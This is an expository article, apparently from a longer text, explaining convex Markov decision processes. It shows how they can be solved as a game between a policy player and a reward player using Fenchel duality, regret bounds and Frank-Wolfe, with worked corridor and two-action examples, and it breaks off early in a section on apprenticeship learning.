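# Solving convex Markov decision processes as a game between a policy player and a reward player

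## Goals defined by how often an agent visits each state

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act over many steps. Usually a designer supplies a reward, a number for each action in each situation, or state, and the agent looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Some goals are instead defined by how often the agent visits each state, with no reward given for any single step. For example, a robot that maps a building should spread its time evenly over the rooms, and a program that learns to drive from recordings should be in each state about as often as the human driver was.

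In a convex Markov decision process (convex MDP), the goal is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state. The problem is also called convex, concave-utility or general-utility reinforcement learning. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that any algorithm for ordinary MDPs can serve as a subroutine for solving this harder problem, as long as a second player keeps changing the reward between rounds.

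### Markov decision processes and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution d₀ for the starting state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always selects the same action in a given state, and stochastic if it selects actions at random in some states.

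Since the process may run forever, total reward could be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value, for some γ between 0 and 1. The agent then maximises

J = (1 − γ) · E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so J is a weighted average of rewards. One can also drop the discount and use the long-run average reward instead, and nearly everything below still holds.

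For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of three rooms, Left, Middle and Right. It starts in Middle, where it can go left or right. From either end room, it can only go back to Middle. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of choosing left.

The occupancy measure of a policy, written d, records the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

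d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s) · π(a | s), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret d(s, a) as a probability averaged over time. If the process halts with probability 1 − γ at every step, d(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s taking action a when it halts. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the agent is in Middle at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so Middle's share is 0.1 · (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) ≈ 0.526. The remaining 0.474 is split between the ends, with 0.474p for Left and 0.474(1 − p) for Right.

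This bookkeeping makes the ordinary objective very simple. The expected reward at step t is the sum over all pairs of Pr(sₜ = s) · π(a | s) · r(s, a). Weight it by (1 − γ)γᵗ, add up over t, and swap the order of the two sums. Each r(s, a) now multiplies exactly d(s, a), so

J = Σ r(s, a) · d(s, a) = r · d.

A policy's expected reward is the inner product of the rewards and the policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of visits to each state-action pair. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward whenever the reward depends only on state and action.

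### The set of achievable occupancy measures

An agent cannot have any visit shares it likes. In the corridor no policy gets Left above 0.474, because every trip there starts from Middle. The general rule is a conservation law. For every state s,

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · d₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). On the left is the total share of s. On the right are the two ways of being there: starting in s, or arriving from somewhere else one step later and so with one more factor of γ. Milosevic and Scherf derive the rule by splitting off step 0 from the definition of d and shifting the time index of the rest. For Middle in the corridor it reads 0.526 ≈ 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.474.

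Together with d(s, a) ≥ 0, these equations describe the achievable set completely. They also imply that the shares add up to 1, because summing the rule over all states gives T = (1 − γ) + γT for the total T, so T = 1. The undiscounted version needs this as a separate condition. These linear constraints define a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and corners, which Zahavy and colleagues call K. For the corridor, K is a line segment from "always left" to "always right".

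Going back from a point of K to a policy is a matter of division:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′),

with any choice at all in states where the denominator is zero. To see that this policy really reproduces d, write x(s) for the total share of s. Once the action probabilities are fixed, the conservation law is a linear system in x, and because γ < 1 it has exactly one solution. The shares in d solve it, and so do those of the recovered policy, so the two coincide.

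*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) uses a textbook result of the same kind to show that a memoryless agent can achieve any visit shares that an agent with memory can. Applying the formula to the visit shares of any policy, however much it depends on its history, gives a memoryless policy with the same shares. The two policies may still behave quite differently within a single run.

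### The convex MDP

A function f is convex if its value at an average of two points is never above the average of its values there. The convex MDP is the problem

minimise f(d) over all d in K.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case f(d) = −r · d. The table lists it with three other common objectives, where d_E is an expert's occupancy measure.

| Goal | f(d), to be minimised | Source of the convexity |
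|---|---|---|
| Collect reward | −r · d | f is linear |
| Cover the environment evenly | Σ d log d (negative entropy) | x log x is convex in each share x |
| Behave like an expert | ‖d − d_E‖² | squared distance to a fixed point |
| Collect reward within limits | −r · d, subject to c · d ≤ b | a linear f on K with a flat slice cut off |

Each of these goals has variants. The entropy may be taken over states alone, as in Hazan and colleagues' work, or over state-action pairs. The distance from an expert's behaviour can be measured in other ways, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, replace hard limits with a quadratic penalty for exceeding them. They also work with tasks of a fixed length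 and keep a separate occupancy measure for each time step. Like Hazan and colleagues, they put a small positive constant inside the logarithm of the entropy. Without it, the slope of x log x would go to minus infinity as x approaches zero, and the slope needs to stay finite because it is used as a cost below.

All four problems are convex in d, but in general none is convex in the policy, not even the plain reward problem in the first row. The nonconvexity comes from the map from policies to visits, not from f. The chance of reaching a room two decisions away, for example, is a product of two action probabilities, so it is not linear in the policy. Hazan and colleagues write the state shares as (1 − γ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹d₀, where P_π is the table of state-to-state transition chances under π. Although P_π is linear in the policy, the inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ is not. Their paper gives a six-state example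 in which averaging two policies action by action yields less entropy than the two have on average. If we average two occupancy measures d and d′ instead, the result still satisfies the conservation law, and because entropy is concave, its entropy is at least the average of theirs.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this situation hidden convexity, meaning that a problem that looks non-convex in its natural variables becomes convex after an invertible change of variables. This is of limited help in deep reinforcement learning, where the algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network that represents the policy, because, as Milosevic and Scherf point out, the map from parameters to occupancy measures is highly non-convex whatever the objective.

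In a small, fully known environment, a convex solver can minimise f over K, and the policy can be recovered from the solution by division. But d has one entry for every state-action pair, which is far too many for chess or Go, and the conservation law contains the transition probabilities, which the agent often does not know. Ordinary reinforcement learning has decades of methods for these conditions, but they all require a reward. A tempting shortcut would be to look for a fixed reward r whose best policies are the minimisers of f, and then run a standard algorithm on r.

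### Why one fixed reward is not enough

Zahavy and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that, for some MDP and some convex f, no stationary reward r has the same set of optimal occupancy measures as f. A stationary reward depends only on the state and action, not on the time or the agent's past behavior.

Every such reward has a deterministic optimal policy, because r · d is linear, a linear function on a polytope attains its maximum at a corner, and the corners of K belong to deterministic policies. For some f, however, no deterministic policy is optimal. The standard example is negative entropy.

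Suppose that the goal in the corridor is to spread visits over the three rooms as evenly as possible. "Always left" never visits Right, and its state entropy is about 1.00 bits. "Always right" never visits Left and has the same entropy. Choosing left half of the time gives shares of 0.526, 0.237 and 0.237 and an entropy of about 1.47 bits, the highest that any policy achieves. *SEMDICE* (2025), a paper on maximising state entropy from previously collected data, contains a similar three-state example. Lin and colleagues use a smaller example with one state, two actions and a single step. The entropy of the action is strictly concave in p, the probability of choosing the first action, and symmetric around ½, so the even split is the unique optimum and both deterministic policies are worse.

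No reward for the corridor makes p = ½ the only optimal choice. For any reward r on the rooms and moves, r · d is a straight line in p. If the line slopes up, the best choice is p = 1, and if it slopes down, p = 0. If it is flat, every p is equally good, so an algorithm that returns "always left" solves the problem as well as one that returns the even split.

The lemma rules out a fixed reward with exactly the same set of optima as f, for which maximising the reward would be enough to achieve the goal. A fixed reward can still have the desired behaviour among its optima, and when f is differentiable such a reward always exists. At a minimiser d∗, no direction within K leads downhill, which means that d∗ also minimises the linear cost ∇f(d∗) · d over K. So d∗ is optimal for the reward −∇f(d∗). In the corridor, this reward is equal in Left and Right, which is why it produces the tie.

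A fixed reward can still achieve some non-linear goals. The optima of a linear reward always form a face of K (a corner, an edge, a flat side, or all of K), and every face is the optimal set of some reward. A fixed reward therefore suffices exactly when the minimisers of f make up a face. If an expert is deterministic, d_E is a corner and some reward has it as the unique optimum, but no reward does this for an expert who goes left seven times in ten. The same problem can arise when visits are limited. If each visit to Left earns 1 but Left's share of visits is capped at 0.3, the best policy goes left with probability 0.3/0.474 ≈ 0.63. This lies in the interior of the segment, so no reward can single it out without the limit.

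Lin and colleagues remark that a non-linear objective cannot be written as an expected sum of fixed rewards. This is true almost by definition and is easy to confuse with the lemma, but it concerns the values that f assigns to policies. A non-linear f may still have the same optimum as a linear one, as with the deterministic expert, so the argument about deterministic policies is needed to prove the lemma.

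*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three general ways of specifying a task and proves that, for each of them, some combinations of task and environment admit no Markov reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a reward to exist for three further classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks. For convex MDPs, the lemma applies only to a reward that never changes, so a reward that responds to what the agent has done so far can still work. Two tools from optimisation can be used to choose one.

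### The Fenchel conjugate

The Fenchel conjugate turns a convex function into a collection of linear ones. For a function f and a vector λ of the same length as its argument, it is

f∗(λ) = the largest value, over all y, of λ · y − f(y).

Take f(x) = ½x² with a single variable. To find f∗(λ), maximise λx − ½x². The derivative λ − x vanishes at x = λ, and putting that back gives f∗(λ) = λ² − ½λ² = ½λ². (This function is its own conjugate, which is a special property of it.)

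The point of the construction is that applying it twice leads back to f:

f(x) = the largest value, over all λ, of λx − f∗(λ).

At x = 3, choosing λ = 2 gives 6 − 2 = 4, choosing λ = 4 gives 12 − 8 = 4, and choosing λ = 3 gives 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, which is the maximum and equals f(3). For any fixed λ, the expression λx − ½λ² is a straight line in x. It lies ½(x − λ)² below f(x) = ½x², so it touches the curve at x = λ and stays below it everywhere else. At each x, the parabola is as high as its highest tangent line, whose slope is the slope of f at x. As Zahavy and colleagues note, a function equals its double conjugate if and only if it is convex and lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity is a mild condition that stops the value at a point from jumping above the values around it.

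Applied to an occupancy measure, the identity reads

f(d) = the largest value, over all λ, of λ · d − f∗(λ).

For a fixed λ, the term f∗(λ) does not depend on d, so only the expected cost λ · d has to be minimised over K. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with reward −λ. A convex goal is the maximum of many such ordinary goals, one for each cost vector, and the vector that attains the maximum depends on where the agent currently spends its time. When f is differentiable, that vector is the gradient of f at d. For plain reward, f(d) = −r · d, the conjugate is 0 at λ = −r and infinite everywhere else, so −r is the only usable cost vector and the reward does not change. The other objectives in the table allow more than one λ, and in the solution method an opponent of the agent chooses it.

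### Regret

An agent whose reward keeps changing needs a yardstick other than total reward, since a bad total may just mean that the rewards were poor. The usual one is regret. Over K rounds (a number here, not the polytope) a learner picks a point xₖ in each round k and suffers a loss ℓₖ(xₖ), where the loss function may differ from round to round. Its average regret is

(1/K) · [ Σₖ ℓₖ(xₖ) − the smallest value, over all single points x, of Σₖ ℓₖ(x) ].

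The comparison is with the best single choice in hindsight, kept up in all rounds.

In a two-round example in the corridor, the loss is 1 for being in Left in round 1, 1 for being in Right in round 2, and 0 otherwise. An agent that plays "always left" and then "always right" has a loss of 0.474 in each round, about 0.947 in total. Any single policy p, kept for both rounds, has a total loss of 0.474p + 0.474(1 − p) = 0.474. The agent's average regret is therefore (0.947 − 0.474)/2 ≈ 0.24. An agent that sees each round's losses before it moves can play "always right" and then "always left", which gives it zero loss and an average regret of about −0.24. Regret can be negative because the agent can change its policy between rounds, while the benchmark is a single fixed policy.

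The policy player in a convex MDP sees the loss before choosing, which most learning problems do not allow. Zahavy and colleagues rely on standard algorithms that can choose without seeing the loss first. Under suitable assumptions, the average regret of these algorithms over K rounds is at most a constant divided by √K, even when the losses follow no pattern. Playing a hundred times as many rounds therefore cuts this bound to a tenth.

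## The two-player game and why its average play solves the problem

### From a convex goal to a game

By the Fenchel identity, f(d) is the largest value of λ · d − f∗(λ) over all cost vectors λ. Minimising f over the achievable set K therefore means minimising a maximum:

min over d in K of f(d) = min over d in K, max over λ in Λ, of g(d, λ),

where g(d, λ) = λ · d − f∗(λ).

This describes a zero-sum game in which the policy player picks an occupancy measure d to minimize g(d, λ), and the reward player picks a cost vector λ to maximize it. The term f∗(λ) penalizes the reward player's choice. Without it, the reward player could always increase g by making every cost larger.

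Λ can be limited to the gradients of f at points of K, together with the limit points of that set, because the best λ for a given d is the gradient ∇f(d). If f has kinks, subgradients (the slopes of lines or planes that touch f from below) replace the gradients. Abernethy and Wang (2017), in *On Frank-Wolfe and Equilibrium Computation*, proved that this set is convex, which matters for the order of play below. Zahavy and colleagues also assume that Λ is bounded and scale it so that no entry of any λ exceeds 1 in absolute value, since most reinforcement-learning algorithms are designed for bounded rewards.

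A very small example shows all the parts. Take one state with two actions, and suppose the agent should choose action 1 seven times in ten. With a single state, the occupancy measure is just the pair of action probabilities, d = (p, 1 − p). Let the goal be

f(d) = ½‖d − target‖², with target = (0.7, 0.3),

which works out to (p − 0.7)². To find the conjugate, maximise λ · y − ½‖y − target‖² over y. The maximum is at y = target + λ, so f∗(λ) = λ · target + ½‖λ‖², and the payment is

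g(d, λ) = λ · (d − target) − ½‖λ‖².

The gradient of f is d − target = (p − 0.7, 0.7 − p). It assigns a positive cost to whichever action the agent uses too often and an equal negative cost to the other. So every vector in Λ has the form (c, −c), with c between −0.7 and 0.3, and the payment simplifies to 2c(p − 0.7) − c². The reward player's best response to p is c = p − 0.7, which makes the payment equal to (p − 0.7)², the value of f.

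### Who moves first

In the formula above, the reward player moves second, after seeing d. Reinforcement learning needs the opposite order, because an agent cannot look for a good policy before it has a reward. The minimax theorem permits the swap:

min over d, max over λ, of g(d, λ) = max over λ, min over d, of g(d, λ).

The right side cannot exceed the left, because moving second never hurts a player. The reverse inequality is harder to prove. John von Neumann proved it in the 1920s for games with finitely many moves, using a result from topology, and Maurice Sion later extended it to games like this one. Sion's theorem requires both sets to be convex, at least one of them to be closed and bounded, and the payment to be convex in d and concave in λ. K is a polytope, so it is convex, closed and bounded. The payment is linear in d, and it is concave in λ because f∗ is a maximum of linear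 functions and therefore convex.

The two-action example shows what goes wrong if K is not convex. Suppose the policy player may only use the two deterministic policies, p = 0 and p = 1. If it moves first, its better choice is p = 1, and the reward player answers with c = 0.3 for a payoff of 0.09. If the reward player moves first, the policy player answers any positive c with p = 0 and any negative c with p = 1, and the reward player's payoff is negative either way. The reward player's best choice is therefore c = 0, which gives a payoff of zero. The policy player does 0.09 worse by moving first. When p may take any value between 0 and 1, the policy player can choose 0.7 and hold the reward player's payoff to at most zero in either order, so moving first is no longer a disadvantage.

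The pair p = 0.7, c = 0 is a saddle point, meaning that neither player gains if only that player changes its choice. In general, if d∗ minimises a differentiable f over K, then d∗ and ∇f(d∗) form a saddle point.

The swapped order also gives a lower bound on the best achievable value. For any λ, the minimum of g(d, λ) over d is at most the minimum of f. Computing this bound means solving one ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with reward −λ.

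### The meta-algorithm

Zahavy and colleagues solve the game by letting the players meet repeatedly. Write N for the number of rounds, since K now stands for the polytope. In each round k from 1 to N:

1. The reward player chooses λₖ, using the policy player's past choices d₁, …, dₖ₋₁.
2. The policy player receives the reward −λₖ and returns a policy with occupancy measure dₖ.

After N rounds, the procedure returns the average d̄ = (d₁ + … + d_N)/N. The procedure is a meta-algorithm because it does not specify how each player chooses, and its guarantee depends only on the two players' regrets.

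Zahavy and colleagues adapted the procedure from Abernethy and Wang, who used it for convex minimisation in general, with the signs reversed. Abernethy and Wang did not claim it as new. According to *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (Wang, Abernethy and Levy, 2021), in 1996 Freund and Schapire popularised the use of low-regret learning to solve zero-sum games, and the idea goes back to Blackwell and Hannan in the 1950s.

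To speak of regret, each player needs a loss function for every round. In round k:

- the policy player's loss for a choice d is g(d, λₖ) = λₖ · d − f∗(λₖ);
- the reward player's loss for a choice λ is −g(dₖ, λ) = f∗(λ) − λ · dₖ.

A player's loss is a function of its own choice, with the opponent's choice held fixed. (Zahavy and colleagues print the two losses the other way round; Wang and colleagues have them as here.)

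### The error is at most the sum of the two regrets

Let R_π and R_λ be the average regrets of the policy player and the reward player over the N rounds, let d∗ be a minimiser of f over K, and let V be the average payment, (1/N) · Σₖ g(dₖ, λₖ). The claim is that

f(d̄) − f(d∗) ≤ R_π + R_λ.

The proof computes V from each player's side.

1. By the definition of the reward player's regret, V = [the largest value over λ of (1/N) · Σₖ g(dₖ, λ)] − R_λ. The smallest total loss in hindsight has become the largest total payment, because the reward player's loss is minus the payment.
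2. For any fixed λ, (1/N) · Σₖ g(dₖ, λ) = g(d̄, λ), since g is linear in d apart from a constant.
3. The largest value of g(d̄, λ) over λ is f(d̄), by the Fenchel identity. So V = f(d̄) − R_λ.
4. By the definition of the policy player's regret, V ≤ (1/N) · Σₖ g(d∗, λₖ) + R_π. The best single choice in hindsight does at least as well as d∗.
5. Each term g(d∗, λₖ) is at most f(d∗), again by the Fenchel identity. So V ≤ f(d∗) + R_π.
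6. Lines 3 and 5 together give f(d̄) − R_λ ≤ f(d∗) + R_π, which is the claim.

The average d̄, which first appears at line 2, is taken over occupancy measures, not action probabilities. The argument does not bound f(d_N), the value of the last iterate. As before, dividing d̄(s, a) by its sum over actions in state s gives a single policy.

The proof does not use the minimax theorem, and Wang and colleagues also have a version that avoids it. The theorem follows from the same argument with one more step. Let λ̄ be the average of the reward player's choices. Since g is concave in λ, the average of g(d, λₖ) over the rounds is at most g(d, λ̄), so V is at most the minimum over d of g(d, λ̄), plus R_π. Combined with line 3, this puts f(d̄) within R_π + R_λ of a value that the reward player can secure by moving first. If both players can drive their regrets to zero, the game has the same value whichever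 player moves first. Abernethy and Wang prove the minimax theorem this way for closed and bounded convex sets in the supplement to their paper, without topological arguments.

If each player's average regret is at most c/√N, the error is at most 2c/√N. With c = 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 40,000 rounds, each of which may include an entire reinforcement-learning run. The choice of players therefore matters much in practice.

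### Choosing the rewards

In Follow the Leader, the reward player picks the λ that would have earned the most against all past rounds. The total payment over rounds 1 to k − 1 is

λ · (d₁ + … + dₖ₋₁) − (k − 1) · f∗(λ).

Dividing by k − 1 does not change which λ is best, and it leaves λ · d̄ₖ₋₁ − f∗(λ), where d̄ₖ₋₁ is the average of the past occupancy measures. The largest value of this expression is f(d̄ₖ₋₁), at the gradient. So the rule is

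λₖ = ∇f(d̄ₖ₋₁), with d̄ₖ₋₁ = (1/(k − 1)) · (d₁ + … + dₖ₋₁).

(Zahavy and colleagues omit the factor 1/(k − 1) from their printed average.) As Abernethy and Wang point out, the reward player never has to compute the conjugate f∗, because it can differentiate f at the average so far instead. Zahavy and colleagues consider this typically the best choice of reward player. In round 1 there are no earlier rounds to average, so the player can choose any λ in Λ.

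The regret of Follow the Leader depends on the curvature of its losses. A function f is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Its conjugate f∗ is then (1/L)-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as the parabola ‖λ‖²/(2L). Each loss f∗(λ) − λ · dₖ has the same curvature as f∗, so the best point in hindsight moves by only about 1/k in round k, and the average regret shrinks like (log N)/N, much faster than 1/√N.

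If the losses are linear in λ, Follow the Leader can keep jumping between opposite ends of Λ, reaching each end just as the other becomes the better choice. Wang and colleagues note that its total regret can then grow in proportion to N, so its average regret never falls. This can happen with goals such as the unsquared distance ‖d − target‖, whose conjugate is λ · target on a ball and infinite outside it, so every loss is linear on Λ.

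Mirror descent copes with linear losses as well, because it limits how far λ may move in one round. It takes the gradient of the latest loss, ∇f∗(λₖ₋₁) − dₖ₋₁, and chooses the λ in Λ that minimises

η · (∇f∗(λₖ₋₁) − dₖ₋₁) · λ + B(λ, λₖ₋₁).

Here η is a step size and B is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance built from a strongly convex function φ by the formula B(x, z) = φ(x) − φ(z) − ∇φ(z) · (x − z). Taking φ(x) = ½‖x‖² gives half the squared distance, and the update becomes an ordinary gradient step,

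λₖ = λₖ₋₁ + η · (dₖ₋₁ − ∇f∗(λₖ₋₁)),

followed by a projection back onto Λ if the step leaves it. Taking φ(x) = Σ x log x for vectors of positive weights gives multiplicative weights, which multiplies each entry by a factor instead of adding to it.

The point ∇f∗(λ) is where f has slope λ, so the gradient step raises the cost of a state-action pair that the agent visited more often than the present costs call for. In the two-action example ∇f∗(λ) = target + λ, and the update is

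λₖ = (1 − η) · λₖ₋₁ + η · (dₖ₋₁ − target).

With η = 1/(k − 1), this is the running average of dⱼ − target over all past rounds, which is what Follow the Leader plays. A constant η gives recent rounds more weight, and the influence of older rounds gradually fades.

With the squared distance, the bound that Wang and colleagues prove for mirror descent limits the total regret to at most B₀/η + ½ηNG², where B₀ is the divergence from the starting point to the best choice in hindsight and G is the largest length of any loss gradient. Increasing η shrinks the first term but raises the second. The bound is smallest at η = √(2B₀/N)/G, which gives an average regret of at most G√(2B₀/N). The bound requires no curvature, but Λ should be bounded, since otherwise B₀ and G may be infinite.

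### Answering the rewards

The simplest policy player plays a best response, which means that in each round it solves the reinforcement-learning problem with reward −λₖ and ignores earlier rounds. It can do this because the reward player chooses λₖ first in each round. Its regret is at most zero because g(dₖ, λₖ) ≤ g(d, λₖ) for every d in K in every round, and summing over the rounds shows that no single d would have done better in total.

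If the policy player plays a best response, the bound reduces to f(d̄) − f(d∗) ≤ R_λ. If it only comes within εₖ of the best reward in round k, its average regret is at most the average of the εₖ, so it can optimize less accurately in early rounds than in later ones. For example, εₖ = 1/√k gives an average below 2/√N, which is no worse than the rate of mirror descent.

Abernethy and Wang also consider a policy player that responds to the average of all cost vectors up to and including the current one. This strategy, called Be the Leader, makes the reward change more slowly from round to round, and its regret is also at most zero. The proof is by induction on N. Suppose that the player's total loss over the first N − 1 rounds is at most that of any single choice, including d_N. The player also plays d_N in round N, so its total loss over N rounds is at most that of playing d_N in every round.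 Since d_N minimizes the total loss over these N rounds, the player's loss is at most that of any single choice.

The policy player can also use a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes one update per round instead of fully solving each problem. This algorithm needs a regret guarantee that holds when the rewards change. Its advantage is that it requires less experience, though how much it requires depends on what the agent knows about its environment.

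### Frank-Wolfe

Follow the Leader and best response together make up a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Starting from some point w₀, Frank-Wolfe repeats two steps:

- find the point vₖ of the set that minimises the linear function ∇f(wₖ₋₁) · v;
- move part of the way there, to wₖ = (1 − γₖ) · wₖ₋₁ + γₖ · vₖ.

With γₖ = 1/k, wₖ is the plain average of v₁, …, vₖ, and the correspondence follows by induction, as Abernethy and Wang show. If wₖ₋₁ equals the average d̄ₖ₋₁, then ∇f(wₖ₋₁) is the cost vector λₖ that Follow the Leader chooses, so vₖ is a best response to λₖ and the new averages also agree. The induction requires the reward player's first move to be ∇f(w₀). Frank-Wolfe never has to project a point onto K, which is a great advantage when K is known only through interaction with an environment.

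The regret bound for Follow the Leader now gives a convergence rate. The gradient of the reward player's loss at λₖ is d̄ₖ₋₁ − dₖ, a difference between two points of K, so its squared length is at most D, the square of K's diameter. Wang and colleagues' bound for a (1/L)-strongly convex loss allows a regret of at most 2LD/k for round k. Summing over the rounds and dividing by N gives

f(d̄) − f(d∗) ≤ 2LD(1 + ln N)/N.

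Frank and Wolfe's own analysis already gave an error of order 1/N for a suitable sequence of step sizes, without the logarithm. The game gives the same rate if later rounds count for more. Let round k have weight k in both players' regrets and in the final average. The six lines of the proof go through with weighted averages in place of plain ones. Frank-Wolfe then has the step size γₖ = 2/(k + 1), and Wang and colleagues obtain

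f(d̄) − f(d∗) ≤ 8LD/(N + 1).

The policy in round 1 is arbitrary, and it makes up 1/N of the final answer if all N rounds have equal weight. Weighting the rounds 1, 2, …, N reduces its share to 2/(N(N + 1)).

| Reward player | Weights | Condition on f | Error after N rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the Leader | equal | L-smooth | 2LD(1 + ln N)/N |
| Follow the Leader | 1, 2, …, N | L-smooth | 8LD/(N + 1) |
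| Mirror descent, squared distance | equal | bounded gradients | G√(2B₀/N) |

All three rows assume exact best responses. Faster rates are possible under stronger conditions. *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (Abernethy, Lai and colleagues, 2018) proves a rate of 1/N² for one class of games and an error that shrinks exponentially in N under additional curvature assumptions. Some variants of Frank-Wolfe also converge exponentially fast on polytopes such as K.

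The method comes with a stopping rule. Putting λ = ∇f(d̄) into the lower bound from the swapped game and simplifying gives

f(d̄) − f(d∗) ≤ ∇f(d̄) · (d̄ − d′),

where d′ is a best response to the cost ∇f(d̄). The right side is the amount of reward by which the best response beats the average under the current reward. The policy player computes d′ in the next round anyway, so the check costs almost nothing once the average occupancy measure is known.

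### Seven rounds of the two-action example

In the two-action example, suppose the reward player starts with λ₁ = 0, which makes both actions equally good, and the policy player chooses action 1. From then on, the reward player follows the leader and the policy player plays a best response. All rounds have equal weight.

| Round | Cost of action 1 | Best response | Average share of action 1 | f at the average |
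|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | action 1 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| 2 | 0.300 | action 2 | 1/2 | 0.0400 |
| 3 | −0.200 | action 1 | 2/3 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | −0.033 | action 1 | 3/4 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.050 | action 2 | 3/5 | 0.0100 |
| 6 | −0.100 | action 1 | 2/3 | 0.0011 |
| 7 | −0.033 | action 1 | 5/7 | 0.0002 |

The cost of action 2 is always the negative of the cost of action 1. When the average share of action 1 exceeds 0.7, the reward player gives action 1 the higher cost and the policy player switches to action 2. When the share is below 0.7, the reverse happens. The value of f does not fall in every round, because a full step towards a corner can overshoot the target.

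Each best response is deterministic, so in every round the policy player chooses either the policy that always plays action 1, which has f = 0.09, or the one that always plays action 2, which has f = 0.49. The last iterate therefore never approaches the solution, although the average does.

Over the seven rounds, the reward player's average regret is about 0.122 and the policy player's is −0.100, so the theorem bounds the error by 0.022. The actual error, 0.0002, is well within this bound. The stopping rule, which needs only the current average and the next best response, gives a bound of about 0.020.

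The general rates greatly overestimate the error here. With L = 1 and D = 2, the bounds for seven rounds are about 1.7 for equal weights and 2 for increasing weights, more than any value that f takes on K. The sum of pⱼ − 0.7 over the rounds so far rises by 0.3 when the policy player chooses action 1 and falls by 0.7 when it chooses action 2. The player chooses action 1 when the sum is negative and action 2 when it is positive, so the sum always stays between −0.7 and 0.3. After round k, the average share of action 1 is therefore within 0.7/k of the target, and the error is at most 0.49/k².

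Increasing weights do worse in this example, even though their general convergence rate is better. They give shares of 1, 1/3, 2/3, 4/5, 8/15, 2/3 and 3/4, and after seven rounds f is 0.0025. Each step is about twice as long as with equal weights, so the average overshoots the target by more.

If the goal is |p − 0.7| instead of its square, Follow the Leader plays a cost of +1 or −1 on p, depending on whether the average is above or below 0.7. The policy player's answers are the same as before, so the average still converges to 0.7. But the reward player's losses are now linear, and its average regret tends to 0.42. The policy player's average regret tends to −0.30, so the theorem's bound stays at 0.12 however long the game goes on. The theorem therefore doesn't prove the convergence seen here, and without a bound that shrinks to zero, there is no reason to expect convergence for other goals.

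In round 10 of the original game, the average share of action 1 is exactly 7/10. The gradient there is zero, so the reward player announces a cost of zero for both actions. Every policy is then optimal, including the two deterministic ones. The answer, 0.7, can be recovered from the record of past play but not from the optimal cost vector, λ∗ = 0, because a different target inside the segment, say 0.2, has the same optimal cost vector.

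### What "reward is enough" can mean

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* claims that any algorithm for ordinary MDPs can serve as a subroutine, so rewards are enough to find the solution, provided that they change. This claim about methods is compatible with the paper's Lemma 1, although the title may seem to contradict it. Stating the problem takes more than rewards, because the designer still has to supply f, and the reward player needs the average occupancy measure to compute the gradient of f.

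Frank-Wolfe reduces smooth convex minimisation over any closed and bounded convex set to a series of linear problems, so linear objectives are "enough" for much of convex optimisation, and the title's claim adds little as mathematics. In convex MDPs, however, the linear problem is reinforcement learning, which has algorithms that work even where nobody could write K down. The reduction makes all of them available for goals they were not designed for.

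Zahavy and colleagues do not claim that the approach is efficient with every choice of algorithm for the subroutine. For a small table of states and actions, they point to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and converges to an optimal policy if it runs long enough and explores suitably. For neural networks, they say only that similar guarantees might hold if the network is large enough. A task in which rewarding states are hard to find stays hard, because the subroutine has to find them in every round. Their experiments are a proof of concept, run in simple grid worlds with a basic, untuned agent.

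They also suggest a heuristic for deep reinforcement learning: feed the changing reward to a standard agent and let it keep learning. The theorem covers such an agent only if its regret is low, and even then the guarantee applies only to the average over rounds. A network that overwrites its parameters as it learns keeps only its latest policy, which in the two-action example would be one of the two deterministic policies.

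## Apprenticeship learning: matching an expert's behaviour

The method is older than the name "convex MDP". *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presented an early version for tasks such as highway driving. Even good drivers find it hard to write down a reward that correctly balances speed, following distance and lane choice. Demonstrating good driving is much easier, so in apprenticeship learning the agent gets recordings of an expert instead of a reward.

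### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features. Each state s has a list φ(s) of n numbers between 0 and 1. In a driving task, these might record whether the car has just hit another car or whether it is in the right lane. The reward is w∗ · φ(s). The agent knows φ but not the weights w∗, whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

The feature expectations of a policy are the average features over its visits,

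μ(π) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s),

and the policy's expected reward is w∗ · μ(π). (Abbeel and Ng leave out the factor 1 − γ in d. With it, μ lies between 0 and 1 in every entry, and the factors of 1/(1 − γ) in their bounds disappear.) Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε has an expected reward within ε of the expert's, whatever w∗ is. The agent can therefore match the expert without ever learning what the expert was trying to achieve.

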